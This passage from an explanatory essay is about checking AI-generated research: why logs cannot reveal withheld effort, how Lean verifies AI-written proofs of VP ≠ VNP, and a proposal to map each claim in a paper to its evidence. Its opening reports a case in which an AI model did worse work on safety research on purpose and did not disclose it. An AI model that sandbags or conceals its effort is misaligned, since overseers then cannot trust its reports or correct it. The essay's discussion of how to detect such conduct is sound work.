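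An auditor also can't tell from logs how well a system could have done. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. An auditor might find every number correct in a paper based on such work. They would have to compare the run with other attempts at similar work to detect withheld effort, and a single set of logs doesn't include those attempts.

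### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can avoid much of this by having software check proofs. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from definitions, axioms and results it has already checked. The check doesn't depend on a reader's judgement, the quality of the writing or trust in the company that released the proof.

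People still have to check that the formal statement means what its authors intend and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, and they have to judge whether the theorem is interesting. But they don't need to follow the proof or see the system's logs to know that the theorem holds. It is still true if the system discarded ten thousand failed attempts before finding a proof that Lean accepts, whereas the best test score from ten thousand variants of an experiment is probably too high.

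A machine-learning paper reports what happened when a program ran on some data. Lean could verify a formula in such a paper, or even that a program computes it correctly. But it couldn't establish that the test data was new, that the comparison with the baseline was fair or that the benchmark suited the question.

People who use Lean often split a long theorem into a map of small claims that different people can work on separately. Ma acknowledges that science outside mathematics has no equivalent of a formal proof, but borrows this idea, proposing that authors provide a map with each paper that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reader could then examine one link without reconstructing the whole argument. Someone would still have to check whether the evidence supports the claim, because an AI system could draw a false link as easily as it writes a false sentence.
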